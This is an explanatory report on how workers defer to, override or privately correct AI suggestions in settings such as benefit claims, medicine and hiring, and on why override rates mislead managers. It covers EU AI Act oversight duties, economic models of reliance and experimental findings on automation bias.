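# Overriding AI suggestions at work: deference, private correction and trust

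## What it means to follow, override or privately correct an AI suggestion

Many workplaces use software that proposes a decision, which a person then accepts or changes. Employers and the public rely on that person to catch the software's mistakes, and European law now does too. Researchers study when people follow the software, when they override it, what they do about the errors they find, and how this affects their trust in the system and in one another.

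A claims handler in an unemployment-benefit office opens a file, and the screen shows a suggested decision to refuse the claim because the applicant worked only ten of the twelve months the rules require. This is an *AI suggestion*, a term that also covers scores, drafts and proposed actions, as long as a person may accept, change or reject them. If the handler refuses the claim, she *defers* to the software, whether she first rang the applicant's old employers or just pressed the button. If she grants it, she *overrides* the suggestion, whether or not she is right to do so.

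She may well not be. Suppose the suggestion is right if the man worked only ten months, and wrong if a former employer filed two more months under a misspelt name that the software failed to match. That gives four outcomes.

| | The suggestion is right (he worked ten months) | The suggestion is wrong (he worked twelve) |
|---|---|---|
| **She accepts it** | She correctly refuses the claim | *Commission error*: he loses a benefit that the rules give him |
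| **She rejects it** | *Under-reliance*: the office pays a claim that the rules exclude | Justified override: he gets his money |

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting the right suggestions and rejecting the wrong ones. Under-reliance, which means rejecting right suggestions, is called *algorithm aversion* when it comes from distrust of algorithms, but it can have other causes. The handler may have misread the file or felt sorry for the man.

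The table leaves out *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the software did not point it out, since these involve no suggestion. Suppose the same software checks payslips for signs of forgery and fails to flag a forged one. The handler makes an omission error if she looks no further because there was no flag. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example from driver assistance. In the weeks before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the company's then president tried the system. He wrote in an email that he had driven past his exits because he was busy with messages and calls.

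Omission and commission errors are the usual symptoms of *automation bias*, which means relying on an automated aid instead of searching for information and weighing it oneself. Kahn and colleagues define it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and the difference matters when counting cases. A handler who accepts forty correct suggestions in a row without opening a file shows automation bias under the first definition, though she has made no error. Under the second, it is hard to show that she relies too much on the software until it fails.

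These terms describe what the handler does with a suggestion, not what she thinks of the software. *Trust* is a belief or attitude about how far one can depend on a system or a person, and reliance is the behaviour. Either can easily occur without the other. She may accept suggestions she doesn't believe when sixty files are due by five o'clock, or double-check a system she thinks excellent on a quiet afternoon. Kahn and colleagues look for the causes of automation bias in the user, in the system's design and in the organisation's rules and training, and add that time pressure, workload and stress can increase or reduce it.

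### Corrections that leave no trace

Suppose the handler spots the misspelt name. She could override the refusal and type her reason into the box. Or she could take the quicker route of fixing the name in the employment record herself, waiting for the software to recalculate, and accepting its new suggestion to grant the claim. The applicant gets the same money either way, but with the quicker route the decision log shows an accepted suggestion. If she also doesn't record the fault or tell anyone about it, she has made a *private correction*, meaning an override or repair that a worker neither records nor mentions to colleagues, managers or developers. The handler at the next desk will run into the same fault without warning, and the developers have no reason to doubt their name-matching. The correction may also be mistaken (perhaps the two months belong to another man with a similar name),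 and nobody else is in a position to notice.

*Concealed use* means using AI without saying so, as when a handler has a chatbot write her refusal letters and passes them off as her own. Surveys find that some workers do this sort of thing. It leads a manager to think that AI is used less in the office than it is. Private correction instead hides the AI's errors, as when a handler quietly repairs the employment record in a system that everyone knows she uses, and it leads the manager to think that the AI is more accurate than it is. One person can do both, by correcting a chatbot's drafts before anybody knows that a chatbot wrote them.

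The handler could instead have talked about it. *Open discussion* means talking with colleagues about a suggestion or an override, either before the decision (a question across the desk) or in a later review (a monthly meeting on disputed files). The evidence on whether this makes people better at catching errors is thin and mixed, even though it sounds like an obvious remedy for private correction.

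### Why an override rate does not measure oversight

An office can easily measure the share of AI suggestions that its handlers override, but a small example shows that this share is weak evidence of whether they check the software.

An AI makes 1,000 suggestions, 900 right and 100 wrong, and two reviewers each go through all of them. Assume for now that rejecting a wrong suggestion always gives the right answer and rejecting a right one a wrong answer, as happens when the only choices are to grant or refuse.

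| | AI alone | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions rejected (of 900) | 0 | 45 | 9 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected (of 100) | 0 | 40 | 76 |
| Override rate | 0% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 100 | 60 | 24 |
| Errors left at the end | 100 | 105 | 33 |

Both reviewers override the AI's suggestions 85 times, but B removes two thirds of the errors, while A leaves slightly more errors than the office would have had with no reviewer.

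A can partly tell wrong suggestions from right ones. She rejects 40% of the wrong suggestions and 5% of the right ones, so she is eight times as likely to reject a suggestion if it is wrong. Somebody who rejected 85 suggestions at random would leave about 168 errors. A's overrides still do more harm than good because right suggestions outnumber wrong ones nine to one, and 5% of 900 (45) is more than 40% of 100 (40). As the software becomes more accurate, a reviewer has to reject an even smaller share of the right suggestions for her overrides to reduce errors overall.

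If a reviewer rejects *w* wrong suggestions and *r* right ones, 100 − *w* + *r* errors remain. She improves on the AI only when more than half of her overrides reject wrong suggestions. If she makes 85 overrides in total, 185 − 2*w* errors remain, so an override rate of 8.5% can leave anywhere from 15 to 185 errors.

The example makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that rejecting a wrong suggestion always leads to the right decision. Where the decision is an amount of money, the handler may replace one wrong figure with another. If only three quarters of the justified overrides end in the right answer, A leaves 115 errors and B leaves 52, so both look worse but the gap between them stays wide. The second assumption is that all errors are equally serious. Suppose that all 1,000 suggestions were refusals, and that the office considers it twice as bad to refuse a deserving applicant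 as to pay an undeserving one. The AI alone then scores 200 points of harm (100 wrongful refusals, counted double) and A scores 165 (60 wrongful refusals, counted double, plus 45 wrongful payments). With this weighting A does better than the AI alone, but if all errors count equally she does worse. Her override rate doesn't show which weighting is right.

Private corrections make the override rate even harder to interpret. If B had made 60 of her 76 justified corrections by repairing the employment record, the log would contain 25 overrides, a rate of 2.5%. A manager could easily mistake the best reviewer in the office for one who accepts every suggestion. To tell A from B, somebody has to find out which suggestions were right, for instance by deciding a sample of the files again from scratch. The sample has to include files where the handler accepted the suggestion, because those files contain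 the 60 private corrections and the 24 uncaught errors.

### From cockpits to language models

The research began in aviation in the 1990s, when psychologists worried about how increasing automation on the flight deck was affecting pilots. They tested this in simulated flights in which an automated aid failed or gave false information. The terms "omission error" and "commission error" come from that work. Later researchers applied them to risk scores (numbers that estimate, say, how likely a defendant is to reoffend), to medical aids that mark suspicious spots on a scan or warn of a dangerous prescription, and more recently to language models and agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own). Kahn and colleagues list policing, immigration and social welfare among the fields where the problem has grown. They count hundreds of incidents in which organisations deployed AI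 or other automated systems without adequate training for users, clear information about the systems' limits, or policies for their use.

These terms apply reasonably well across settings, but checking a suggestion differs a good deal from one setting to the next. A pilot who doubts a warning can often look at another instrument. A judge who doubts a risk score has no such check because the score predicts something that hasn't happened yet, and if she detains the defendant, she may never learn whether he would have reoffended. A language model's draft can be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth, so the user may edit it rather than accept or reject it whole. A person using an AI agent may see only a request to approve the last step, after the software has taken many others out of sight. Findings from one setting are evidence about the others, but the strength of that evidence depends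 on how similar the checking is.

### What European law requires, and from when

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's published version of 27 July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk while those systems are in use. The provider (the firm that puts the system on the market) must build in oversight measures, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to take, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stop it safely. They must also be free to decide not to use it at all, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in a particular case.

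Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. This wording covers both accepting output without checking it and trusting it too much.

The article secures the claims handler's power to override and her chance to know about her own bias, but it does not require her to record an override or tell a colleague about one. Its only provision on several people checking the same output concerns remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by face or similar features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate for policing,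 migration, border control or asylum. The article does not require the two people to discuss what they see.

It is still a challenge to define clear standards for effective oversight, or for when an overseer recognises automation bias, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). An inspector who asked the benefit office for its override rates would get the same figure for A and B.

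*Article 26*, in the original wording published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor how the system works, keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. Private corrections make monitoring and reporting harder. The log may contain the handler's corrected record and her accepted suggestion but no sign that the software first got the case wrong, so her employer may not learn of the fault.

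Whether these duties apply to a claims handler depends on where she works. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The Commission classes this system as high-risk even though a case handler is involved. The law firm Arthur Cox also reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that having a human in the process has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. However, software that manages claims for a private health insurer falls outside the Act's high-risk category for insurance, which covers risk assessment and pricing.

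One of the odder exemptions from the high-risk duties covers a tool that summarises medical reports for a handler deciding on healthcare benefits. In the Commission's account, the tool is exempt partly because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding, which is the step that a person with automation bias skips.

As of October 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply. Under the original Act, all rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties, citing delays in preparing technical standards and the national bodies that will check compliance. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including public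 benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates.

Systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the amendment sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030, even if they are not redesigned. A benefit office that has its software running by December 2027 and doesn't change the design has until that deadline to comply.

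## Models of when to check, follow or override

A handler who receives an AI suggestion decides whether to spend time checking it and then, given what she knows, whether to accept or override it. Two short formulas describe what a sensible person would do. They are illustrations with invented numbers, but they make it easier to see what the published models add.

### Two simple rules

Checking pays when

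*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Suppose one suggestion in ten is wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs €200. A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 200 = €16 on average, so the handler should do it if it takes less than €16 of her time.

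This optimistically assumes that checking never makes things worse. Reviewer A in the earlier example rejected 40 wrong suggestions but also 45 right ones. If those rejections all came from her checks, and each rejection of a right suggestion also cost €200, a check by A would lose the office €1 on average, even if her time were free. The same calculation for Reviewer B gives an average gain of €13.40 per check.

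After checking, the handler has some idea of the chance *q* that this particular suggestion is wrong. Say that accepting a wrong suggestion and rejecting a right one both cost *L*. Say also that she expects extra blame, which she counts as a cost of *b_o*, if she overrides and turns out to be wrong, and *b_f* if she follows and turns out to be wrong. Overriding then costs her (1 − *q*)(*L* + *b_o*) on average, and following costs her *q*(*L* + *b_f*). She should override when

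*q* > (*L* + *b_o*) / (2*L* + *b_o* + *b_f*)

The threshold is 0.5 when there is no blame or when the blame is equal on both sides. With *L* = 100, *b_o* = 100 and *b_f* = 0, it rises to 0.67, so a handler who is 60% sure that a suggestion is wrong will follow it. Overriding would do 40 points of harm on average, against 60 for following, but she also expects 40 points of blame for overriding, which brings its total to 80.

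Blame can also make people more likely to override. A specialist whose colleagues would think less of her for following a computer's wrong suggestion might have *b_f* = 100 and *b_o* = 0. Her threshold is 0.33, so she overrides some suggestions that she thinks are probably right. Only experiments can show how large these image concerns are.

The worried handler can avoid blame by correcting the suggestion privately, since this leaves no override in the log. Her threshold then returns to 0.5, which is good for the applicant. So an office that punishes wrong overrides may get workers who follow bad suggestions or workers who quietly fix them, and its log will look the same in both cases.

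### What private correction does to the record

Suppose the software makes 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong. The handlers correct 80 of the errors but log only 10 of the corrections. They miss the other 20 errors, which surface later, say on appeal. The record therefore contains 30 of the 100 errors.

| | What happened | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions (of 1,000) | 100 | 30 |
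| Accuracy of the software | 90% | 97% |
| Value of a check (*d* = 0.8, *L* = €200) | €16 | €4.80 |
| Cost of a check | €10 | €10 |

A manager who trusts the record will conclude that checks cost twice what they bring in, and cut them. Each check was actually gaining the office €6, so the cut loses it €6,000 per 1,000 files. The checks look even worse if she also takes *d* from the record, which shows that handlers caught only 10 errors in 1,000 files and so makes a check worth €2.

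Once the checks stop, all 100 errors get through. If they all surface, the software's accuracy seems to drop from 97% to 90% although nobody has changed it, and an alert manager could work out why. But people whom the office wrongly refuses don't always appeal. If only one error in ten surfaced, the recorded accuracy would be 99%, and the manager would probably think she had been right to stop the checks.

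The handlers can prevent this by logging a little over half of their corrections. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile only if more than 6.25% of suggestions are wrong, so the record must contain at least 63 errors. Twenty surface anyway, so the handlers need to log at least 43 of their 80 corrections. A manager who suspected private corrections could also scale up the recorded errors, but she would need to audit a sample of files to know by how much.

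### When people fear going against a recommendation

The blame term has a close counterpart in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022). The paper models a person who chooses between a safe and a risky option, such as a judge who can jail a defendant or release him on bail. The judge sees a recommendation and has private information, for instance from the defendant's answers in court. She interprets the recommendation correctly and wants the same outcomes as the software's designer, except that she feels an extra loss if she goes against the recommendation and is wrong.

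The extra loss might come from an audit or a malpractice suit. It might also come from *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, if people treat the recommended action as their starting point. When the two kinds of error are equally bad, the model's threshold for releasing a defendant against a recommendation to jail him is the one given by the override rule above with *b_f* = 0.

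As the extra loss grows, people follow recommendations more and their decisions get worse, because they stop acting on some of their private information. A recommendation can even be worse than none. Suppose half of all applicants qualify for a benefit, the handler on her own is right 90% of the time, the software is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the software is wrong 79% of the time. With *L* = 100 and no blame for following, she overrides it as long as the extra loss from a wrong override is below about 286. Above that, she always follows, and her error rate rises from 10% to 30%. Without the extra loss, a recommendation that she interprets correctly could never make her decisions worse on average.

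McLaughlin and Spiess suggest designing the software to recommend an option less often if people are afraid to reject it. In the bail case that option is jail, since a judge who jails a harmless person will rarely be found out. They also suggest that the software withhold its risk score in borderline cases.

An employer could test this model by changing the penalty for wrong overrides without changing the software. If people follow recommendations just as often afterwards, fear of blame was not affecting them. Hiding borderline scores would be a sharper test, because it should improve decisions if the extra loss is large enough and worsen them if there is none. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) have since compared different recommendation algorithms in an online simulated hiring task.

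Some evidence makes it doubtful that people generally follow AI suggestions too much. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found a similar under-response in fact-checking, which they attribute mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. Judges also often override risk scores, according to *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). Overriding could still carry an extra loss that encourages people to follow AI suggestions, since a stronger bias against following could hide its effect.

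### Why a supervisor may never learn which is better

The rules above assume that the worker knows roughly how often the software is wrong. She has to learn this from experience, and de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, show how experience can mislead her forever. They consider someone such as a doctor who decides on biopsies with the help of a machine that is either better or worse than she is. She finds out whether the patient needed a biopsy, and revises her belief about the machine, only when she orders one. They call this *verification bias*. The more she believes in the machine, the more she lets its advice override her own judgment.

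Suppose a doctor has one of two machines. The better one flags 90% of patients with tumours and 10% of healthy ones, the worse one flags 80% and 20%, and her own accuracy lies in between. She has the better machine but doesn't know it. Of her next 1,000 patients, 50 have a tumour, and the machine flags 45 of these along with 95 healthy people. If she follows it, each tumour she finds raises the odds that she has the better machine by one eighth (90% against 80%), and each false alarm halves them (10% against 20%). After 45 tumours and 95 false alarms, she has lost almost all trust in the machine.

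She then returns to her own judgement and orders biopsies for some patients the machine did not flag. The results show her when the machine was right not to flag a patient, so her trust recovers, she starts to follow it again, and the cycle repeats. She overlooks that the 860 unflagged patients were also evidence, since the worse machine would have left only 770 unflagged.

The opposite mistake can happen when most patients do need a biopsy and the machine is the worse one. Most of its flags turn out to be right, and the doctor never sees the tumours it missed because she doesn't look for them. She may settle for good on the belief that it is better than she is. Applied to these invented numbers, the formulas in the appendix by de Véricourt and Gurkan give endless hesitation about the better machine if up to about 40% of patients need a biopsy. Lasting faith in the worse one becomes possible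 above about 60%. (This assumes that her belief about the machine determines whose judgement wins when they disagree.)

The hesitating doctor does not dislike machines, but an observer who saw her override a better one year after year would probably diagnose algorithm aversion. In its press release on the research, ESMT Berlin (2023), the authors' business school, makes the same point about people who systematically override algorithms.

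To test the explanation, a hospital could give doctors the later outcomes of patients who had no biopsy. If doctors still hesitate as much as before, something else is causing the hesitation. The model also gives some reason to be cautious about open discussion as a remedy. When doctors who all follow the same flags pool their cases, they have more evidence, but it is one-sided in the same way. They would learn more by following up some of the patients whom nobody flagged.

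### When the worker has information that the software lacks

The best reason to let people override software is that they sometimes have information it lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspect that people use this information badly. They hypothesize that a person averages her own estimate and the algorithm's using weights that stay the same from case to case, whether or not she has valuable private information. They call this *naïve advice weighting*.

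Suppose the software suggests a monthly benefit of €1,000 on each of two files. For the first, the handler has learnt from an employer by phone that the applicant's wages were higher, so she estimates €1,200. For the second, she has only a hunch that the benefit should be €1,100. If the phone call was reliable and the hunch was worthless, she should enter €1,200 and €1,000. If she always enters the midpoint between her figure and the software's, she will enter €1,100 and €1,050. She then relies on the software too much in the first file and too little in the second, but a manager who looked only at her average reliance might see nothing wrong.

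Researchers can test this by giving people extra information in a random half of the cases. If people with the information move further from the algorithm's figure, as a share of the gap between the two estimates, they are not using a constant weight. If the hypothesis is right, showing the handler which facts the software used should help, because she could then see when she has something to add.

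She may find it hard to tell, though. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges can consider things missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but that fatigue and a defendant's demeanour also influence them. A judge might easily mistake one kind of influence for the other.

People can also go wrong when they agree with the software. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who may combine her own information with an AI recommendation imperfectly. In their model, how much the AI adds to what the person already knows is one of the main factors in whether it helps. The paper's subtitle mentions a related problem, *correlation neglect*, which means treating overlapping sources as if they were independent.

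If the handler and the software each get one yes-or-no answer in ten wrong, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 1.2% chance that both are wrong when they agree. But if both read the same employment record with a misspelt name in it, they may make exactly the same mistakes, and then the chance is 10%. With the earlier figures of *d* = 0.8 and *L* = €200, checking an answer they agree on is worth about €2 in the first case and €16 in the second. A handler who ignores this overlap will skip checks she ought to do.

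### Better software and lazier checking

So far the worker's effort has depended only on whether a check is worth making. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add a manager who can't order the worker to make an effort and must decide whether the worker or the AI gets the final say. The worker then chooses how hard to look for the best option, knowing how often the AI will find it. Whichever lacks the final say reports its findings to the other.

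The worker tries less hard as the AI gets better, because her effort matters less often. She also tries less hard when the AI has the final say, unless she and the manager want exactly the same thing. In that case, it makes no difference who decides.

In that case, the simplest version of the model assumes that the burden of effort rises with its square. Without an AI, the worker makes a full effort and always finds the best option. With an AI that finds it half the time, she halves her effort, and at least one of them finds it in 75% of cases. With an AI that finds it 90% of the time, she cuts her effort to a tenth, and that figure is 91%. Unless the AI is perfect, the manager gets worse results with it than without it, though the worker saves some effort.

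In this model, if a better AI reduces the worker's effort enough, a manager may do better with an AI that is less reliable than the technology allows. She may even want what Athey and colleagues call an "antagonistic" AI, which suggests options the worker dislikes so that the worker tries harder to find her own. I don't expect many employers to try this, and the model leaves out a good deal. In its main version, the AI either finds the best option or finds nothing, so it never makes the confident wrong suggestions that lead to commission errors.

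It also assumes that everyone knows how good the AI is. Qi and Wang (2026) drop this assumption in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a worker divides limited capacity between doing each project well and doing more projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a more capable AI raises the combined output of worker and AI. If she overrates it, she withdraws too much effort from each project, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total output. If she underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly. Private corrections could lead workers to overrate an AI, for instance when a new handler reads that the software is 97% accurate and plans her day around that.

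The two models differ on workers who judge the AI correctly. Athey and colleagues find that a better AI can still make results worse. In Qi and Wang's model, it raises total output, although the firm's profit may fall because the firm pays for the AI. The findings differ because the manager in the first model gains nothing from the effort the worker saves, while the worker in the second puts that effort into more projects.

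Both models predict that workers will spend less effort on each case after an upgrade they know about, so it would be evidence against both if the time per file and the number of checks stayed the same. To tell the models apart, a study would have to record how many files the handlers finish and how many errors they leave, and ask them how accurate they think the software is.

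## How often individuals follow wrong suggestions in experiments

Researchers running an experiment know which suggestions were wrong, often because they planted the errors themselves. This lets them tell good overrides from bad ones, which a manager can't do from an override log alone. Results vary widely, from experiments where people followed most of the wrong suggestions to experiments where they gave the AI too little weight even when it was right.

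### Students with a fallible cockpit aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a simplified flight display. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever the plane passed a marked point on the map or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times in a little over an hour. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

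The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew it might fail in both ways, and that the map and gauges were always right. They could have avoided all these errors by looking at another part of the screen.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
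| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Right responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Right responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. The students with the aid still did better overall than those without it. They gave about eleven more right responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and about six fewer on the other twelve. At those rates, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about one event in five, assuming the students would have been no more careful with a worse aid.

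The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability, so blind faith does not explain these errors. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of the events and gave the right instruction 82% of the time. Both figures were actually 94%.

Skitka's counts don't show whether the students who followed a wrong instruction looked at the gauges and disbelieved them or never looked. It is plausible that many didn't look, because the joystick task needed constant attention.

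### Why doctors' error rates look so low

Experiments with doctors often report much lower rates, partly because the researchers count differently. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, while seeing the estimates of a real AI that made its own mistakes. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

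In 38 of the 560 aided judgements, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, which the AI had favoured. Rosbach and colleagues call this an automation bias rate of 7%, and they cite an earlier review that found rates of 6% to 11% in other branches of medicine. In another 29 judgements, the AI corrected an expert who had been wrong alone. By this measure, the AI misled the experts more often than it helped them, although it brought their estimates closer to the truth on average. Some of the 38 errors may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert's estimate for the same image could easily change from 27% to 23% over two weeks, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how often such changes cause errors.

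The 7% can't be compared directly with the 65% in the flight simulation because the two figures have different denominators. Skitka divided the errors by the number of wrong instructions. Rosbach and colleagues divided theirs by all aided judgements, including those where the AI was right and this kind of error was impossible.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and then kept or changed their own. In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these cases, which is 35% of the 48 but only 2% of all 736 answers.

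The gap between the overall rate and the rate when the AI is wrong is even wider in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of AI assistance for pathologists. The paper reports harm from adopting the AI's errors in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so pathologists adopted a harmful error in about one in ten of the cases where it was wrong.

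A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system can reasonably look at the small percentages, together with the errors the AI helps doctors avoid. With Chanda and colleagues' model, doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But a regulator who expects doctors to catch the AI's errors needs the larger percentages. Even these are too favourable, because they leave out cases in which the doctor and the AI made the same mistake.

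A randomised trial of language-model advice found that errors in the advice greatly lowered doctors' diagnostic reasoning scores, but it did not measure how often doctors followed the errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors with error-free suggestions. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment.

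If the whole loss fell on the three faulty cases, it came to about 28 points on each. But no group worked without AI, so part of the loss may come from lacking a correct suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one. A doctor who spotted an error and ignored it had to rely on her own knowledge, while doctors in the other group had a correct suggestion for the same case. The trial is good evidence that the quality of the suggestions matters even to trained doctors, but it does not show that they would have done better without any.

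### Puzzles and job applications

Some of the highest rates of following wrong advice come from experiments with short reasoning puzzles. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

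Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Participants in their experiments accepted the AI's faulty reasoning 73% of the time and overruled it 20% of the time, according to the Ars Technica report *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. The Next Web reported an acceptance rate of 80% from the same research, perhaps for a different set of answers.

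Some participants would have got the puzzle wrong without the AI, so neither percentage measures how many people's answers it changed. Faulty advice consistently lowered accuracy in these experiments, which is better evidence of the AI's influence.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua used a task closer to a real job. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs for a software engineering post, and gave a random selection of them an algorithm's recommendations. The quality of these recommendations varied between recruiters. He expected people with a better AI to make less effort, as Athey and colleagues' model also predicts. According to a summary by Harvard's D3 research institute, recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically.

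This does not yet show that they chose better, since people ought to accept a good algorithm's recommendations more often than a bad one's. Ethan Mollick, a business scholar quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, goes further and says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none. Collins asks in his title whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel, and sometimes it may be. If the good algorithm alone chose better candidates than recruiters who thought hard about its advice, the firm would do best with recruiters who accepted everything. Ruling this out requires comparing the recruiters with the algorithm alone as well as with one another.

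A hiring algorithm can also be systematically wrong, by favouring one group of applicants. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study cited in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), reports that biased recommendations from language models altered people's hiring decisions. Scepticism about AI may not protect recruiters much against this. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who had expressed doubts about AI could end up accepting its inconsistent recommendations.

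### People who ignore good advice

In some experiments, people reject correct suggestions at least as often as they follow wrong ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on subjects including skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfakes and rearrests. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and people disagreed with it in about a third.

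When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The AI disagreed correctly in 21 of every 100 cases and incorrectly in 13. So in every 100 cases, people kept about 14 errors that the AI's answer would have corrected, about five times as many as the two to three errors they adopted from it.

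In about ten further cases, the person and the AI were both wrong, and there was no disagreement that might have made someone take another look.

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also gave AI predictions too little weight, as did people who checked facts with AI help. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study seemed reluctant to accept estimates that contradicted their own, whether or not the AI was right. The flight simulation therefore can't be taken as typical of how professionals use AI.

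The same person can rely on the AI too much in one case and too little in the next. On average, the pathologists' final estimates lay about halfway between their unaided estimates and the AI's. They gave the AI's estimate less weight when it was poor, but still moved towards it. This partly fits the hypothesis of Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong that people average two estimates with fixed weights, although here the weights varied.

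Berger and colleagues used a model of advice-taking to separate two explanations for such results. People may be too reluctant to use advice in general, or they may be unable to tell good advice from bad. They found both problems. An employer who told staff to trust the AI more would reduce the first problem but would also make them follow more of its errors.

### Reliability, time pressure and experience

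In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experimental studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) report that people tend to check a system less when they think it is highly reliable. Fewer mistakes can still get through if the system itself makes fewer errors. Suppose an upgrade cuts the software's errors from ten to two per 100 suggestions, and staff who used to catch 80% of the errors now catch only 40%. The number they miss falls from two to 1.2 per 100 suggestions.

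Romeo and Conti report that people are more likely to trust a system too much when it is hard to check that it is working correctly. Skitka's students could check easily, but they also had a joystick to attend to, and even a glance at a gauge took attention away from it. A claims handler with a long queue may be in a similar position.

The AI led the pathologists to the wrong side of the threshold equally often with and without the time pressure of a ten-second countdown, in 19 of 280 judgements each. But with the countdown, these wrong estimates were further from the truth, by 28 percentage points on average instead of 19. The pathologists also moved further towards the AI's estimates in general, 54% of the way rather than 48%. Nineteen errors per condition is a small number, and a countdown only roughly simulates the pressure of a heavy caseload. Earlier experiments disagree on whether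 time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less.

Time pressure and rewards both affected how well people did on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but faulty AI answers lowered accuracy regardless. People deferred to the AI more often if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or enjoyed effortful thinking less. These results suggest that a bonus for accuracy does not make everyone check AI answers carefully.

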